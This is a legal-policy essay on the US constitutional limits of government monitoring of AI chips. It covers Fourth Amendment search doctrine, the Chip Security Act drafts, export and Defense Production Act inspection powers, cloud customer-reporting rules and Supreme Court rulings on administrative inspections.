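# Civil-liberties limits on monitoring AI hardware: warrants, the Fourth Amendment and public consent

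## What is monitored, and what counts as a search

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the chips that supply it. Compute monitoring is any government-required collection of information about where those chips are, who uses them or what work they do. Some monitoring already happens. American exporters must file a record with the government when they ship AI chips abroad, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing. Other kinds exist only as bills, revoked orders or engineering proposals.

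In the United States, the main constitutional limit on such monitoring is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Since the states ratified it in 1791, judges have had to work out how it applies to telephone calls, cars and mobile phones. As in those cases, the first question about much compute monitoring will be whether the government has conducted a search at all.

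### Why governments look at chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can pass on, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains how this helps governments regulate them. Training a leading system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers, count them and measure their capabilities. A few companies, sometimes only one, dominate each of several key steps in chip design and manufacturing, so a rule has to cover only a few firms.

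The chips are also expensive enough that a single truckload matters. In May 2025, federal agents took AI hardware from a New Jersey warehouse. According to a Justice Department *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the hardware was worth about $30.3 million and included 91 boards built to carry eight Nvidia H200 processors each, plus older boards and servers.

A regulator who counts chips will see the biggest AI projects but miss a small, specialized, dangerous one. AlphaFold 2, which beat human experts at predicting protein shapes, needed about a hundredth of the computing that went into GPT-4, and the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling as methods improve. This is partly good for civil liberties because it gives regulators a reason to leave most people alone. Heim and colleagues proposed exempting small-scale and non-AI computing altogether. They also warned that intrusive monitoring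 could leak personal and commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

### From a report to a raid

The mildest form of monitoring is a report that a company writes about itself. Exporters file one electronically with US Customs and Border Protection for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any shipment that needs an export license. The government learns only what the exporter chooses to tell it about the goods and their destination, which may be of little use. In the New Jersey case, a second Justice Department *Criminal Complaint* (2025) from the same investigation alleges that a shipping company's filings described goods as "adapters" bound for a freight facility near Toronto and left the export classification blank. Training runs can be reported in the same way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required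 developers to report plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under such a rule, officials learn that a large model is planned and who is building it, without seeing the data or the model.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the government can learn about them through those companies. A know-your-customer rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would make cloud companies identify their customers and report some of them. According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a study in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the draft would have collected the names, addresses, means and sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses of foreign customers training certain large models, along with the fact of the training run. The government would get this information from the cloud company, possibly without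 ever speaking to the customer. No such duty is currently binding, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Cloud companies already routinely see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes through them. Heim and colleagues note that this information alone can hint at the work being done, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

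In the usual proposal for location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The chip's maker or a government office could then tell whether the chip is plausibly in the approved country, but would learn nothing about what it is computing and little about which building it is in. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept signals of this general kind, company attestations, or inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls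 Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this."

In a physical inspection, a person enters the room, counts the chips and checks them against a list. The inspector cannot help seeing what else is there, which may include a competitor's machines or an unreleased design. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill refers to "periodic" audits, when only random or short-notice visits stop an operator from moving incriminating hardware out beforehand. The objection is sound as far as detection goes, but surprise visits will also raise constitutional problems, because surprise is a large part of what makes a visit by officials intrusive.

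Workload verification would check what a chip is doing. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe firmware (software built into the chip) that could record whether a training run had passed a legal threshold, or save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They want the firmware not to collect the training data, and they call the information it would collect limited. A developer might disagree, because the weights are, for most purposes, the product. Bernabei and colleagues themselves ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, and how they would secure what they collect. Large cloud companies also now sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's data even from the cloud operator while the chips process it, so the operator may have nothing to hand over.

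A criminal search is the most intrusive form of monitoring. In the summer of 2025, investigators searched the office of ALX Solutions, a chip exporter in El Monte, California, and seized two phones. Prosecutors say in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that the phones held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Agents in such a search can learn nearly everything about a business, including matters unrelated to chips, but they search only one suspect. Milder forms of monitoring collect less from each company but cover many companies that nobody suspects of anything, a practice with a long history in Fourth Amendment law.

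### What the Fourth Amendment requires

British customs officers in the American colonies carried writs of assistance, standing court orders that let them search shops, warehouses and homes for smuggled goods without naming a suspect. The Boston lawyer James Otis argued against the writs in 1761 and lost. In England in the same decade, ministers issued warrants to arrest whoever had written and printed an offending newspaper and to seize their papers. The victims sued and won damages. Lawyers call such orders general warrants, because they leave the officer to decide whom to search and what to look for. Americans wrote the Fourth Amendment largely to abolish them. Much of the colonial anger came from merchants whose premises officials had searched for contraband.

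The first half of the Fourth Amendment protects the right of the people to be "secure in their persons, houses, papers ..." against unreasonable searches and seizures. "Effects" means personal property, which includes chips. The second half allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, backed by an oath, and with a particular description of "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized."

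Courts use two tests for a search, and meeting either is enough (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Under the older test, the government searches when it gets information by physically intruding on protected property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days, and the Supreme Court held that attaching the device to gather information was a search. The other test comes from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Under that test, the government searches when it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Federal agents in *Katz* listened to a man's calls through a microphone on the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Court held that this was a search even though they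 never entered the booth.

An inspector's entry into a locked data hall without permission easily meets the first test. A chip that reports its position through a factory-installed feature is much harder to classify because no agent has touched it, so a challenger would probably have to rely on *Katz*. *Katz* may not protect customer records at a cloud company, because under the third-party doctrine, information voluntarily given to a company generally loses Fourth Amendment protection.

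A seizure of property, unlike a search, is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Agents who haul away pallets of processors have seized them. Checking a chip's location remotely leaves the owner in full possession of it. If an official could also switch the chip off remotely, the owner would have a far stronger argument that it had been seized.

Once there is a search or seizure, it must be reasonable, and ordinarily that means officers need a warrant supported by probable cause, meaning facts that give a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place to be searched. The New Jersey investigation shows what such facts look like. A logistics company's representative told agents that pallets of Nvidia hardware were waiting in its warehouse, and supplied photographs of opened boxes. An undercover agent then watched two workers cover Nvidia labels with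 the name "Sandkyan", a brand that seems not to exist. A judge would have had little trouble with that. (The agent who swore to this account did not state whether anyone obtained a search warrant. Officers can also search with the consent of whoever controls the premises.)

Particularity, the requirement that a warrant describe the place and the things, would be easy to satisfy for those pallets at that address. It would be harder to satisfy in a shared data center, where a warrant for "all AI servers" would also cover the work of people unconnected to the investigation. In a similar case in 2024, police had ordered Google to identify every phone near a crime scene, and a federal appeals court held that this "geofence" warrant amounted to a general warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026)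 the Supreme Court decided that police conduct a search when they obtain such data, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether a warrant can authorize it.

Routine compute monitoring fits poorly with the requirement of a warrant based on probable cause. It collects information from every large user of chips to find the few who break the rules, so the government has no facts pointing to any particular user when it collects the information, and therefore no probable cause. Defenders of a monitoring rule have to argue either that it involves no search or that it falls under an exception, such as the one that permits some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries.

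### Whom it protects and whom it binds

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people, though courts often give companies less protection. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers arrested the owners of a lumber company, seized its books and papers while the owners were in custody, and photographed the papers. The Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors use what they had learned, and held that the company's rights were protected as well as the owners'. Each holder's rights are separate, so if one firm owns a data center, a second owns the chips in it, and a third owns the model in training, each can challenge only an intrusion on its own property or privacy.

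Location also affects Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Amendment did not cover a search in Mexico of property belonging to a Mexican citizen with no voluntary ties to the United States. The Chip Security Act committee text that Rehman quotes applies to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so many of the chips' owners would have little or no Fourth Amendment claim.

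The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. A cloud company does not violate it by searching its own servers for its own reasons and telling the police about something alarming it finds. The Amendment does apply if the company becomes a government agent, a private party whose search counts as the government's own because the government compelled or prompted it. The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when this happens. Lu explains that some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others will also treat the company as an agent if the government compelled the search.

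The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they discover them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because it had chosen to do so. Lu expects that courts would have treated the 2024 draft cloud rule the same way, because it covered only training runs the company already knew about. A law that forced cloud companies to open customers' training data would be much riskier, since there is no public sign that they do this for their own purposes. The legally safest rule would therefore give a regulator only information that cloud companies already have.

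### What a court can do about it

The best-known remedy for an unlawful search is exclusion, which bars prosecutors from using the evidence at trial, but it has large exceptions. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Exclusion also only helps people who are prosecuted. A company that has committed no crime but objects to reporting where its chips are needs a court order that stops the program. Such challenges can succeed. After community activists in Baltimore sued over police aircraft that recorded a very large part of the city for twelve hours a day, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the police needed a warrant.

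No court appears to have applied any of these rules to compute monitoring. The chip-smuggling prosecutions may eventually produce a decision about a search, but the June 2026 order in a Houston case, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), concerned which government documents the defense could see. Courts nearly ruled on a related question in 2016, when the FBI insisted that Apple give it access to a dead terrorism suspect's iPhone. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the FBI paid an outside party to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the case didn't settle whether the government can make a company provide such access. For now, anyone judging whether a monitoring rule is lawful has to reason from the older cases about whatever most resembles a chip or a data center.

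## What the laws, rules and bills would require

Federal measures written for AI chips and models have so far mainly called for reports and records. The power to enter a building comes from older statutes on military supply and exports. New rules often rely on those statutes for their authority, so the government can have strong inspection powers even when a rule requires only modest reporting.

### Reports on models, clusters and customers

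President Biden's October 2023 order created two reporting duties. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This duty began at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, even if they never trained a model on it. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power. The provisional threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training.

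Both duties applied inside the United States, and neither allowed officials to enter a building or involved a judge. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president steer industry toward military needs. Commerce began collecting reports under it in early 2024. That September it proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover plans for the following six months, but it never finished the rule. Critics argued that Congress had meant the statute for military supply, not AI safety oversight, but President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this. The revocation left the statute unchanged, so a later president could try to reimpose the duties without new legislation.

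The January 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have carried out an order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, which Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. The proposal also added a duty about AI. Because the identity checks came from the earlier order, they would have applied to all foreign customers, whatever they used the servers for. Cloud companies would also have had to ask American customers to identify themselves, because they could not otherwise tell which customers were foreign.

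Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, cloud companies would have kept the records of their customers' identities themselves and certified their procedures to Commerce each year. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have had 15 days to report it to the government, giving the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the kind of chips involved. Neither the identity checks nor the reports would have needed a judge's approval. Commerce has never made the rule final.

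### Inspection powers already in force

The Defense Production Act gives the president far more power than the 2023 order used. Section 705 lets the president require reports from any person, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records and "premises or property", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. On its face, this wording covers a data center in Virginia. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inspection and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If Congress let the Act lapse, the power would continue for two more years.

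Section 705 does not mention a warrant. A judge becomes involved when someone defies a subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony) and the government asks a court to enforce it. The recipient then gets precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before the recipient can be punished for refusing it. The section has no comparable step for physical inspections. The government may not publish information it obtains under the section if the president considers it confidential, unless withholding it would harm the national defense.

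Commerce has similar powers over exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its officers may inspect the records of anyone subject to the Act, issue subpoenas, search and seize controlled items, and visit foreign buyers before Commerce licenses a shipment or after the goods arrive. Abroad, they depend on the host government to let them in. As with the Defense Production Act, a court enforces the subpoenas. The statute also authorizes officers to execute warrants, which suggests that Congress expected them to need warrants for some searches, but it does not specify which ones.

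It is unclear how far these export powers apply inside the United States. American export regulations formally cover nearly everything in the country, so a literal reading of the power to inspect "items" could cover chips that no one plans to export. A court would probably hesitate to read it that way for a data center with no connection to exports, but the government would have a much easier case for inspecting an exporter's warehouse.

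### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would add chip tracking to this export law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Rep. Bill Huizenga followed with a House bill a week later. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before its export. Companies with export licenses would have to report any credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

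The Senate bill covered more than chip location. Commerce would have had to study additional measures, including workload verification and ways to change how smuggled chips work, and then require any it judged appropriate. It could therefore have required monitoring of what chips compute without another vote in Congress. The bill's only privacy provision was an instruction to "prioritize confidentiality" when imposing those later measures.

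Later drafts called for less intrusive technology. Huizenga's August 2025 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dropped workload verification from the list of things to study, although Commerce could still examine "any other method" it thought fit. The draft also specified that it did not require a kill switch, a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or a hardware-based location check. It added two human checks, periodic on-site audits and certifications by American companies, as ways to satisfy the law. The drafters were still unsure about the central register and left a note in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

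The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the committee vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government described a voice vote, but neither account shows much sign of opposition.

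Rehman compared the committee's text with the original and found that the deadline for the first security measures had doubled to a year. The committee's text also changed the 2025 bill's "shall" to "may" for the later, stronger measures, so Commerce could choose whether to require them. Rehman calculates that, in the worst case, those measures might not bind anyone until about four years after the Act passes.

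In June 2026 Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let Commerce choose among audits at the chip's approved destination, attestations that all chips are accounted for, location checks using timed signals, and other methods that show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company.

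This choice matters for civil liberties because the companies with the strongest claim to Fourth Amendment protection would face the least intrusion. An attestation can come from an American company or its subsidiary, provided the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia might therefore satisfy the law with an attestation, while a local competitor would have to admit auditors. The legislation also leaves open who the auditors would be. If Commerce sends its own officers, the government is clearly doing the inspecting. If chipmakers audit their customers because Commerce requires it, a court would have to decide whether the chipmakers have become government agents.

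The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten full-time employees to write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. This implies that officials would do little inspecting themselves, since ten people with those duties could not also audit data centers around the world.

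Later versions required less of the chips themselves but more information from companies. The 2025 Senate bill let Commerce require information for its register only from companies with an export license or similar authorization. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or shipping a chip that is going abroad, including a warehouse's security contractor. The Budget Office, which found a similar duty in the March version, expects firms to have the information readily available and the cost to be modest.

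The Budget Office also separates firms that need an export license from firms that do not. It does not count new license conditions as mandates, because nobody can presume that the government will approve an export. This is a budget accounting rule, but government lawyers could make a related argument in court that a company that accepts a license also accepts the monitoring that comes with it. They could not make that argument about a firm that never applied for a license.

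The trigger for a report has also changed. The 2025 text required a license holder to report once it had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's text of March 2026 instead requires a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A long network fault could be enough, so the government could receive reports about companies that nobody has any particular reason to suspect. The June amendment softened this, so that Commerce "may" include such a requirement in its rule.

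The register is optional in every version, which Rehman considers a mistake, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. A civil libertarian might object to the register for the same reason, since information Commerce collected to catch smugglers could end up being used for a different purpose. The June amendment applies the export law's existing confidentiality rules but sets no date for deleting old entries.

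The Act is mainly about chips abroad. Commerce can verify the ownership and location only of chips that have been exported or transferred in a foreign country, and the June amendment adds that nothing in it "directs" Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. That wording does not prohibit Commerce from doing so, and the clause that authorizes the register does not mention exports. On a literal reading, Commerce could therefore list domestic chips, but it would have to get the information under a different law, because the amendment lets it demand information only about chips going abroad.

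No draft gives a judge a role in approving an audit or a location check. The June amendment treats any violation as a violation of the 2018 export law, which carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. It also carries over that law's exemption of Commerce's decisions from the usual rules on notice, public comment and court review, although it does require public consultation on the new rules. A company would therefore have few ways to challenge a demand it thinks is unwise. It would have a better chance of getting a court to hear a constitutional claim, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims.

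Passage now looks likely. Congressional leaders agreed to put the Act and two other export bills into the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The text came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The wording had changed with each earlier draft, so the June amendment is only a guide to what would become law.

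The defense bill may also revive part of the 2024 cloud proposal. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips. A cloud company would have to know who and where its customers are to tell when it needs a license. Unlike exported chips, chips that a customer abroad uses remotely may be in Virginia. Depending on how Commerce writes the rule, it could therefore reach domestic data centers that the Chip Security Act does not cover.

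### Proposals that reach inside AI companies

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Enforcing the ban would require evidence about what a model can do or how its developer trained it, which a list of chip locations cannot provide. Most of that evidence is on the developer's own machines. The constitutional questions would be harder than for export tracking because the targets would be American companies at home.

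Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in November for legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies and let the government block risky training runs, though he opposes a general pause. An evaluator inside a company would see unreleased models and training methods, far more than an auditor who counts processors would see. A company that invites evaluators in has consented, but requiring it to admit them in order to keep training models looks much more like a compulsory inspection. The legality of that requirement would depend on who employs the evaluators, what they may look at, and whether the company can first take its objections to a neutral decision-maker.

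### The right to compute

Some states have moved instead to limit government restrictions on computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first state law of its kind, and legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. The Act treats private ownership and use of computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction on their lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act's examples of such interests include preventing fraud and stopping nuisances from data centers.

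The test in Montana's Act resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The Fourth Amendment requires only that a search be reasonable, so Montana's Act, as written, protects computing more strongly. But the Act applies to restrictions on owning or using computers, and the state could argue that a duty to report a cluster restricts neither. A rule that banned running an unregistered cluster would plainly fall under the Act.

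Montana's law also binds only the state and its local governments. Federal law overrides state law where they conflict, so the Act could not shield a data center in Billings from a valid federal inspection. The Act could stop Montana from setting up its own monitoring program, although a later legislature could repeal the Act.

### The federal measures compared

| Measure and status | Information, and who supplies it | Who holds it | Entry to premises | Judge's role | Chips inside the US |
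|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked January 2025) | Training plans, security and test results from developers; location and size of large clusters from their holders | Commerce | No | None | Yes |
| 2024 cloud rule (never final) | Identity, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers, and their large training runs, from cloud companies | Cloud companies keep identity records; Commerce receives training reports | Not for the routine checks and reports | None for the routine checks and reports | Yes, when foreign customers rent them |
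| Defense Production Act, section 705 (1950) | Records, reports and testimony from any person, as needed to administer the Act | The federal government | Yes | Enforces subpoenas | Yes |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Records and testimony from people subject to export law | Exporters keep records; Commerce may inspect them | Yes, to inspect controlled items and check buyers abroad | Enforces subpoenas; issues warrants | Yes, though the limits are unclear |
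| Chip Security Act, Senate bill of May 2025 | Location and user of each exported chip, from license holders | Commerce | No express power; Commerce chooses how to verify location | None | No |
| Chip Security Act, House amendment of June 2026 | Location and user of exported chips, from anyone in the supply chain | Commerce, if it keeps a register | Audits abroad, as one option | None | Not required |

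## Court rulings on inspecting business premises

Neither the Defense Production Act nor the 2018 export law specifies when officials need a warrant to inspect premises. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has ruled on that question for apartments, warehouses, workshops, quarries, junkyards and hotels, and a judge hearing a data center case would start from those rulings.

### Warrants that need no suspicion

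In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant was living in ground-floor space, apparently in breach of the building's permit. The tenant turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him for refusing. The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that he had a right to refuse. Without a warrant, the Court reasoned, an occupant cannot know whether the law requires an inspection of his rooms, how far the inspector may look, or whether anyone authorized the visit. He could challenge the inspector only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

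The tenant also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the city had reason to think his own rooms broke the housing code. The Court disagreed because inspectors cannot see faulty wiring from the street and can find it effectively only by checking every building from time to time. A judge may therefore issue a warrant if the building meets the agency's reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, which can be as simple as the type of building or the time since its last inspection. This is an administrative warrant, which permits a regulatory inspection. It requires no evidence against the particular occupant, so it would suit a routine count of chips.

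The Court had three reasons for thinking housing inspections reasonable, and they apply to chip counts to different degrees. First, cities had inspected buildings for generations with public support, which is not true of chip counts. Second, the Court thought no other method would find the hazards. This applies to chips if officials distrust companies' own records, though reliable location verification would weaken it. Third, housing inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. The Court contrasted them with police hunting for stolen or contraband goods, who could not search a whole city in the hope of finding them. A data center operator would certainly quote that passage, because smuggled chips are contraband. The government could reply that a count checks whether everyone's records are accurate, and that a shortfall may have an innocent explanation, such as failed chips sent to a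 recycler.

On the same day, the Court applied the warrant rule to businesses. The owner of a locked Seattle warehouse had been convicted and given a suspended $100 fine for refusing to admit a fire inspector who was checking buildings across the city. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court reversed his conviction. It compared the inspection to a subpoena for company records, which the recipient can ask a judge to review before facing any penalty. The Court saw no reason to give a company less protection against a physical inspection than against a subpoena.

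Justice Clark, dissenting in both cases, predicted that cities would print these warrants in pads of a thousand and that judges would sign them without thought. He also doubted that people would let inspectors in voluntarily. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had refused about one in six visits (2,540 of 16,171). San Francisco, which made refusal a crime, had fewer than ten refusals in a year. These figures suggest that the threat of punishment accounts for much of the cooperation inspectors get, but they mostly concern homes, and a company that needs export licenses from the Commerce Department has more reason to cooperate than a Portland homeowner did.

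The Court returned to the question in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no, it had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, and the Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three. The agency could get a warrant without any evidence against the company, but it had to show that it had chosen the company under a neutral plan. Such a plan might set how often to inspect each industry based on how many people work in it.

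The government had objected that owners would hide hazards while an inspector went to court. The Court answered that an inspector can obtain a warrant without telling the owner and then come back unannounced. A warrant requirement would therefore still allow the surprise visits that Rehman wants for chip audits. The Court also said that a warrant is useful even when the judge has no suspicion to assess, because the judge confirms that the law authorizes the inspection and that the agency is following its plan, and the owner learns the limits of the inspection from the warrant.

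Like the workplace-safety law, section 705 of the Defense Production Act fails to set out how officials should choose whom to inspect. If an operator refused entry, officials relying on section 705 would probably need a warrant, unless the operator belonged to a closely regulated industry. They could base the warrant application on the scope and purpose of the inspection, which the Act requires them to define first.

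### Industries that inspectors may enter without a warrant

A closely regulated industry is a trade so heavily regulated that courts allow some inspections without a warrant. The Supreme Court developed the idea in two cases, *Colonnade* (1970), about a caterer who served alcohol, and *Biswell* (1972), about a pawnbroker with a federal license to sell sporting guns. The Court reasoned that people who go into such trades know that inspectors will come. In *Barlow's* the government argued that this was true of every company in interstate commerce, and the Court replied that accepting the argument would turn the exception into the rule.

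In July 1978, a federal inspector went to a Wisconsin quarry to check whether its owner had corrected 25 safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop and get a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) that the inspector did not need one. Mining was among the country's most dangerous industries, and inspectors had much less discretion under the mining law than under the workplace-safety law. The mining law required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, and owners could learn from detailed standards what inspectors would look for.

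The mining law also kept inspectors from forcing their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to sue for an order forbidding future refusals, and the owner could raise special privacy concerns in that lawsuit. In an earlier case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. An AI company would want the same protection for an unreleased model.

Dewey's company argued that federal regulation of quarries had begun only in 1966, too recently to count as a long tradition. The Court thought that a rule based only on how long an industry had been regulated would be absurd, because inspectors could then never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant, however carefully Congress designed the program. This passage is the most useful in these cases for anyone who wants warrantless inspections of AI data centers.

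The Supreme Court stated the exception most fully in *New York v. Burger* (1987). In 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and the book in which state law required him to record cars and parts. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three.

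The Court first asked whether the industry was closely regulated. Owners of yards that dismantled cars had to register, pay a fee, keep the book, and display their registration number, or face criminal penalties. Many other states had similar rules. The statute dated only to 1973, but the Court treated these yards as a new branch of the old junk trade, which New York City had regulated for at least 140 years.

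Closely regulated status alone does not make a warrantless inspection lawful. *Burger* sets three further conditions:

1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulation. New York had one in reducing car theft, which cost more than $225 million in 1976.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. Stolen parts passed through junkyards quickly, so the Court thought officers needed to come often and unannounced.
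3. The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope. New York's law allowed them only during business hours, only at vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, and only to examine the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

New York's highest court had struck the statute down because it thought the inspections were really a way to catch criminals. The Supreme Court held that a state can fight car theft with both criminal law and business regulation. It considered the inspections regulatory because they helped keep the trade honest and parts traceable, even though police officers carried them out and could make arrests. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow *Burger* under the state constitution, so state inspectors there have less freedom than federal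 ones.

### Hotels and the right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Operators who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave operators no precompliance review, meaning a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an officer's demand before they had to comply. Without such review, the Court noted, officers could search a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, and the operator could still refuse only at the risk of arrest.

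The Court required little of officers. An officer could fill in a simple subpoena on the spot, without evidence of a violation. A hotel that objected could take the demand to an administrative law judge, though most would not. If the officer reasonably suspected that someone would alter the register in the meantime, he could guard it. Justice Scalia called this proposal "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland", arguing that seizing a book is hardly less intrusive than reading it. His objection would be stronger for a data center. Officers could watch the loading dock for a few days without disrupting the operator much, but to preserve evidence of what the chips were computing, they might have to stop machines that customers were paying for.

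The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that hotels, unlike those industries, posed no inherent "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Hotels had to obtain licenses, collect taxes and change the sheets between guests, but so many businesses face similar rules that, if these were enough, almost any business would count as closely regulated. The Court cited a brief on this point from Google, which owns many data centers and supported the motel owners.

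Scalia thought it meant little that the Supreme Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries, because the Court chooses its cases. Lower courts had added pharmacies, nursing homes, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. In his view, the exception depended on what people expect when they enter a trade, not on danger. AI companies do better under Scalia's test than under the majority's. The government can make a serious argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but it would struggle to show that people who built data centers expected inspections without warrants.

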